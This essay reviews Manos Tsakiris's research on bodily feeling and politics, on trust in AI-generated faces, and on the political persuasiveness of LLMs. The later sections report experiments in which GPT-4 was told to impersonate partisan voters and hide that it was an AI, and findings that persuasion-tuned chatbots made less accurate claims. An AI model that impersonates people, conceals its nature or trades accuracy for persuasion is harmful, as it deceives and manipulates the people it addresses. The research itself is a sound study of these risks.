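In the 2021 paper, Tsakiris and colleagues criticised political psychology for relying on correlations. An influential study had linked conservatism to stronger bodily reactions to repulsive images, but other researchers had failed to replicate it. The following year Tsakiris co-authored a correlational study himself, with stronger safeguards. *Sensitive liberals and unfeeling conservatives* (Ruisch, Von Mohr and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people who perceive their internal bodily signals well tend to be more left-wing or more right-wing. It was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected the data.

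They predicted that people who perceive their bodies well would be more conservative. Earlier research suggested that such people rely more on gut feelings, and that people who trust their intuition tend to be conservative. Disgust was a second possible link, since it arises partly from signals in the gut, and easily disgusted people tend to hold more conservative views on social questions. In a pilot study of 100 students, those who described themselves as more aware of their bodies were more conservative (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and trusted their intuition more (0.38).

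For the main studies, the team replaced these self-descriptions with heartbeat tests. Participants in a Dutch laboratory did a heartbeat detection task, in which people typically hear tones and judge whether they are in time with their heartbeat. A large American sample did a test online while a webcam measured their pulse. Contrary to the prediction, greater sensitivity was associated with liberalism, mainly in the American sample.

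The change of measure may explain why the pilot result did not hold, because people who think they are attuned to their bodies are not necessarily good at detecting their heartbeats. Heartbeat tests also have problems, as the dispute over counting tasks showed, although judging tones prevents people from scoring well by counting seconds.

The result does not refute visceral politics, the theory that bodily states affect politics. The theory does not predict whether people who are more sensitive to their bodies lean left or right, so it would have fit either result, which is a weakness. The weaker Dutch evidence also makes it unlikely that interoception pushes people towards the same ideology everywhere.

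*The embodied roots of disgust*, a later preprint, raises a further problem for the original reasoning. In a sample of 632 Americans, it reports a link between being easily disgusted and being Republican only among people with low interoceptive sensibility, meaning those who believe they are less attuned to their bodies. If this is right, the explanation through disgust fails for people who consider themselves more attuned, the group it was meant to cover.

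### The Centre for the Politics of Feelings

Tsakiris gained an institution for this research in September 2021, when the Centre for the Politics of Feelings opened at Senate House in London. The University of London's School of Advanced Study, Warburg Institute and Institute of Philosophy run it in partnership with Royal Holloway's psychology department. The Warburg project inspired the centre, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *NOMIS releases first NOMIS Insight film featuring Manos Tsakiris, BIAS project* (2022).

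NOMIS also funds the Centre, with an award of £1,000,000 for a first period ending in August 2024 (University of London, *Centre for the Politics of Feelings*). The full project period is 2021 to 2027 (NOMIS Foundation, *Centre for the Politics of Feelings*).

The Centre studies how emotions and their physiology, together with reasoning, shape political behaviour, and how politicians and others exploit emotions. Its founders argued that no single discipline could do this. Political scientists had mostly inferred emotions from what people said and did, while neuroscientists often ignored history and culture. The plan was for a core team of early-career researchers, joined by visiting senior scholars, to combine methods from neuroscience, psychology, political science, data science and media research. The founders expected the work to be relevant to coming challenges for democracies, including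 climate change and AI.

### Where people feel politics

*Politics embodied* (Vik, Galvez-Pol and colleagues, 2026), with Tsakiris as senior author, is the Centre's largest recent study of bodily feeling. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 1,021 Americans to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and kept 992 after data quality checks. Each participant coloured outlines of a body to show where they felt more or less sensation during anger, anxiety, depression, disgust and hope. They did the same for the political version of each emotion, after choosing a political issue that made them feel it.

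The researchers compared the maps point by point. They also combined the size, intensity and spread of the coloured areas into a single score they called embodied impact.

| Emotion | Share of the body map that differed between versions | Embodied impact of the political version |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28.2% | About the same |
| Anxiety | 3.4% | Lower |
| Depression | 100% | Lower |
| Disgust | 83.1% | Higher |
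| Hope | 68.7% | Lower |

Political depression deadened sensation in the body much less than ordinary depression did. Political disgust was less concentrated in the stomach and throat than ordinary disgust, and its body map had almost the same shape as the map for anger. Vik and colleagues conclude that political emotions have their own bodily patterns. This is a fair description of disgust and depression but a stretch for anxiety, since nearly 97% of the map showed no significant difference between political and ordinary anxiety.

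The comparison also changed more than one thing. People had a specific issue in mind for the political emotions, but only the name of the emotion for the everyday ones. "Depression" on its own may suggest an illness, while depression about an issue suggests disappointment. Vik and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of emotion are hard to match, and propose adding a specific non-political situation, such as disgust at something physically contaminated. That would be a much better test of what politics contributes.

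Participants who leaned Democratic scored higher than those who leaned Republican on all four negative political emotions. The averages were 0.547 and 0.514 for political anger, and 0.518 and 0.461 for political depression. The two groups did not differ in how intense they said their emotions were. Vik and colleagues suggest that people may have "ideological bodies", but also note that the Democrats had recently lost a presidential election. The defeat is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same difference appeared for everyday emotions.

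This fits the American result of Ruisch and colleagues, although painting sensations on an outline is very different from detecting a heartbeat. Interviewed by Dolan (2026) for *You don’t just think about politics, you physically feel it*, Vik warned against concluding that Democrats are less rational.

People with higher embodied impact for political emotions also reported more political participation, such as voting, protesting and signing petitions. The researchers found no such link for everyday emotions or intensity ratings, and no link between embodied impact and hostility towards the other party. In Royal Holloway's *Study reveals how we feel political emotions* (2026), Tsakiris said that embodied political emotions "are what drive democratic engagement".

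The data do not support such a strong claim. The survey asked about recent participation, so people had acted before the researchers measured their feelings, and going to a protest may itself make someone feel politics more strongly. Vik was more careful, and told Dolan that only studies following people over time could show which causes which.

### Adolescents and motivated reasoning

Tsakiris is also the scientific lead of a European doctoral network on how young people come to engage with democracy. Royal Holloway's *New research will discover how Generation Alpha engages with politics* (2022) describes a four-year project on people aged 12 to 21, with twelve early-career researchers at universities in the Netherlands, Austria, Greece, Poland and the UK. Tsakiris said that dissatisfaction with politics could push young people towards apathy or towards populism and disinformation.

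CORDIS's *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on the Politics of Adolescence and Democracy* lists among the network's publications a study of motivated reasoning, the tendency to favour information that suits one's political side. Some researchers hold that reflective people are more prone to it because they are better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), which has Tsakiris as last author, tested this claim. The study was preregistered, and 504 people in the UK gave 4,963 ratings of news messages.

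Participants favoured messages that suited their side. On political topics, the more reflective participants were probably slightly less biased, contrary to the theory that reflection makes political bias worse. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.

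## AI-generated faces and political messages, 2022 to 2026

Tsakiris had used news photographs to study how people decide whether a picture is real. By 2022, AI could produce convincing portraits of people who never existed, and his group at the Warburg Institute began studying these. In *On the realness of people who do not exist*, Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), with Tsakiris as last author, tested whether people can tell such portraits from photographs, and whether believing a face is real makes people trust it more.

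### Telling GAN faces from photographs

A GAN face is a realistic image of a person who does not exist, made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. One generates faces from random numbers. The other receives either a generated face or a photograph of a real person and classifies it as real or fake. Training uses the second network's errors to adjust both networks until the generated faces are hard to distinguish from photographs. The researchers took their GAN faces from a public website and their photographs from the collection used to train the generator.

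Four people rated 100 GAN faces for how real they looked, and the researchers kept the top 50. Four other people did the same for 100 photographs. The researchers wanted to test faces of the quality that an advertiser or propagandist would pick. The selection suits that purpose, but it means that the results do not apply to GAN faces in general.

In the first study, 107 people saw each of the 100 faces for three seconds and judged it real or fake. The odds of a "real" answer were 1.77 times as high for a GAN face as for a photograph (95% range 1.25 to 2.49). The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that people would judge the photographs real more often.

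That figure overstates the difference. It comes from a statistical model that holds other features constant, including attractiveness. Participants tended to doubt attractive faces, and the GAN faces were more attractive overall, so the adjustment probably widens the gap. Sensitivity, or d′, is a simpler measure. It is positive when people sort the faces correctly, zero when they can't tell them apart and negative when they tend to get them the wrong way round. The first group's d′ of −0.13 corresponds to calling about 66% of the GAN faces and 62% of the photographs real.

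The researchers repeated the test with other groups in a third and a fourth study:

| Group | Faces | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| First study | Selected | −0.13 |
| Third study, told about GAN faces at the start | Selected | 0.15 |
| Third study, told later | Selected | 0.05 |
| Fourth study | Selected | 0.05 |
| Fourth study | Rejected during selection | 0.30 |

The two values of 0.05 do not differ significantly from zero, so only one of the four groups that judged the selected faces found the GAN faces more real than the photographs. Another group was slightly better than chance. The safer conclusion is that people can barely tell good GAN faces from photographs, as Nightingale and Farid had also found earlier that year. People did better with the rejected faces, some of which had obvious flaws.

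Older participants were more likely than younger ones to judge GAN faces as real. The average age in every group was under 30, so the samples contain little information about elderly people.

### Trusting a face

For the second study, the researchers invited the first group back after three months and analysed data from 55 people. Each participant saw a face and then, for four seconds, a cloud of letters below a number, which was supposedly the pictured person's estimate of how many letters there were. The participant then gave an estimate, with a possible bonus for accuracy. The researchers had told participants that real people had tried hard to get the number right, while an algorithm had chosen the numbers for GAN faces at random. In fact all the numbers were random, and there were always 200 letters. The researchers measured conformity to a face by how close the participant's answer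 was to the number shown with it.

The researchers predicted in their preregistration that people would conform more to GAN faces than to real ones, but whether a face was GAN-generated or real made no detectable difference. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers sorted the faces by whether each participant had judged them real three months earlier. Excluding exact copies, participants' answers were about 8% closer to the numbers from faces they had judged real. The odds of copying a number exactly were also 1.33 times as high for those faces.

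The third study tested this again with 232 new people and found weaker support. Participants again copied the supplied number exactly more often when they judged the face real, but only if they knew about the GAN faces. Answers that weren't exact copies were no closer to the supplied numbers for faces judged real. The participants also judged the faces after the estimation task instead of before it, so some may have called a face real because they had just relied on it.

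The third study mainly tested how knowing that some faces were artificial affected conformity. Half the participants learned this at the start, and the other half only after giving their estimates. The informed group conformed less, but the effect was modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the informed person would be the less conforming of the two about 59% of the time.

Tucciarelli and colleagues interpret this as an erosion of social trust. Copying a number is a narrow measure of trust, but the result still matters because the suspicion probably did not help the informed group. The random numbers clustered around 200, with about two thirds within 25 of it, so they were a useful guide to the right answer. The warning also did not clearly help people spot fakes, since the two groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity.

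Tsakiris came up with the idea for the research with Raffaele Tucciarelli and Neza Vehar, and helped write the paper. Tucciarelli and Vehar designed the experiments, Vehar ran them, and Tucciarelli analysed the data.

In an article on deepfakes for The Conversation in January 2023, Tsakiris advised readers to look more critically at faces online, run reverse image searches, and distrust social media accounts that reveal little about their owner or have unusually many followers. He also wanted better software for detecting fake faces, which social media platforms could adopt. The software matters more than the searches, because a reverse image search can expose a stolen photograph but will usually find nothing for a newly generated face. General warnings also have the drawback that his own third study found.

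Other groups have since added to the findings on faces. According to Australian National University's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* (2023), people judged White AI faces to be human more often than photographs of White people, but this did not hold for faces of people of colour. Amy Dawel, the senior author, attributed the difference to training data made up mostly of White faces. The ethnic mix of the faces may therefore affect whether an experiment finds GAN faces "more real than real". Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a study in which people rated faces made by diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, as more trustworthy than real ones.

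### GPT-4 against political consultants

Tsakiris's next study of AI was about political text. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI. The team collected the data in late 2023 and published in July 2025, so the study is best read as a historical record of how persuasive one early model was when it wrote single short messages.

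The researchers used the term partisan role-play for instructing an LLM to argue in the language and beliefs of a political party's supporters. The idea came from a Russian operation during the 2016 US presidential election, in which the Internet Research Agency ran thousands of automated accounts that posed as liberal Americans to discourage other liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton. An LLM could do this impersonation cheaply. There were also psychological reasons to expect it to work, since people are more easily persuaded by those who resemble them and by arguments that appeal to their own side's values.

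The 4,955 participants were Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The experiment covered three issues: whether vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether US elections are rigged, and whether deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of nine conditions. A control group read nothing. The others read one message on each issue, and for a given participant all three messages argued for the stated position or all three argued against it. That gave two conditions for each of four kinds of author:

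- human political consultants
- plain GPT-4
- GPT-4 playing a Democrat
- GPT-4 playing a Republican

Eight consultants from US firms wrote 18 messages, three for each side of each issue. They had the same basic task as plain GPT-4: to persuade a reader in under 200 words. GPT-4 was also told to write about 187 words, the consultants' average, and not to reveal that it was an AI. The role-playing versions also had to avoid naming their party or referring openly to liberals or conservatives. After each message, participants answered four questions that measured their support on a 100-point scale.

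Overall, role-play messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those in the other party's voice or messages from GPT-4 without role-play. On two issues, however, a matching voice was more persuasive than a mismatched one, by 4.3 points for the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points for the case against vaccine mandates.

This was not a strong test of role-play. Participants correctly identified the party behind a role-playing message only 46% of the time, so many may not have noticed that it was meant to sound like their own side. A real influence operation could name the party, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this might have a larger effect.

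The researchers always scored support for the "for" version of a position, so a message arguing against deportations succeeds by lowering the score. When messages argue against a position, a negative difference between GPT-4 and the consultants therefore means that GPT-4 was more persuasive. Role-playing GPT-4, which wrote in the voice of the reader's own party, differed from the consultants by 4.24 points when arguing for a position and by −1.08 when arguing against. It was more persuasive in both cases, but only the first difference was significant. Plain GPT-4 differed from the consultants by 3.01 and −2.35 points. Both differences were significant, though the researchers had not preregistered that analysis.

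In the next table the signs are reversed where necessary, so that a positive number always means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants.

| Message | Role-playing GPT-4 | Plain GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 6.69 | 4.14 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 5.94 | 6.27 |
| Elections are not rigged | −1.58 | 0.86 |
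| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.15 | 1.49 |

GPT-4's leads are significant on the first three messages, which lean right, but not on any of the last three, which lean left, although plain GPT-4's lead on deportations is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The left-right split also explains why role-playing GPT-4 appeared better at arguing for things than against them, since two of the three "for" positions lean right and two of the three "against" positions lean left. When results are averaged by political direction, role-playing GPT-4 led the consultants by 5.8 points on right-leaning messages and trailed them by 0.5 on left-leaning ones.

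All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had difficulty recruiting conservatives. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the consultants may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs, and that conservative consultants might have done better. They see no clear sign that the consultants put less effort into the right-leaning messages, which were about as long as the left-leaning ones. They also note that GPT-4 matched the consultants even on left-leaning messages.

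The point about length is weak, because the consultants had a limit of 200 words and a half-hearted message can fill that space as easily as a good one. There were also only three human messages for each position, so one or two bad ones could account for much of a gap. The left-leaning comparison is more trustworthy, and in it GPT-4 roughly equalled professionals arguing for their own side. But even these professionals were not doing their usual work. Consultants may be more used to writing slogans and speeches, and they often work on their material in teams for weeks.

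### Suspicion of human writing

At the end, participants chose the most likely author of the messages from eight options, such as an average person, a political activist or an AI language model. The AI was the most popular answer for both human and AI messages, and 25% of those who had read only the consultants' messages chose it. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues earlier in 2023 that used the same question, only 5% suspected an AI.

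Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people were becoming suspicious of all text without getting better at recognising AI, and compare this with the GAN face studies. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because awareness of fakes changed how people behaved in the face studies, while this experiment did not test whether readers who suspected an AI were harder to persuade.

Tsakiris had a supporting role in this work. Kobi Hackenburg and Lujain Ibrahim conceived the research, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the paper. Tsakiris and Ben Tappin helped develop the methods and revised the paper. Tsakiris also obtained the funding through the NOMIS grant for his Centre.

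His own comment on AI from this period was about racial bias rather than political persuasion. On Bluesky in autumn 2025, he shared a news story about an AI system that had apparently mistaken a Black student's bag of Doritos for a gun. He asked whether AI could have the bias that people show when they have to tell weapons from harmless objects, the kind of task he had used in his 2017 study of heartbeats and stereotypes. He suggested bringing AI into the laboratory to find out. A single incident can't settle the question, but an experiment could, by showing a system the same object with people of different races.

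### From single messages to conversation

Researchers soon moved from single messages to chatbots that respond to what a person writes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 LLMs on 707 political issues. Post-training (further training of a finished model, here partly for persuasion) made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most convincing. These findings may help explain why role-play had achieved so little, since it also tries to persuade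 by fitting a message to its audience.

These experiments did not show that chatbots were more persuasive than other kinds of campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. A chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video.

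The best evidence on how AI compares with human persuaders came in June 2026, from a study that involved Tappin but not Tsakiris. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of people in typed conversations about UK policy. One group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the topics a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

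The researchers traced the advantage to the quantity of information that AI supplied. In the first experiment, AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second, AI had a 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching, but the lead disappeared when the researchers limited AI's replies to roughly human length and speed. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

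Limiting the AI gave strong evidence that volume matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the limited version. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it does not prove that the claims were responsible. The conversations were also typed, which suits an LLM, and the canvassers might have done better face to face.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

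The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a study. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, where its visible effects are much smaller than the experiments suggest.
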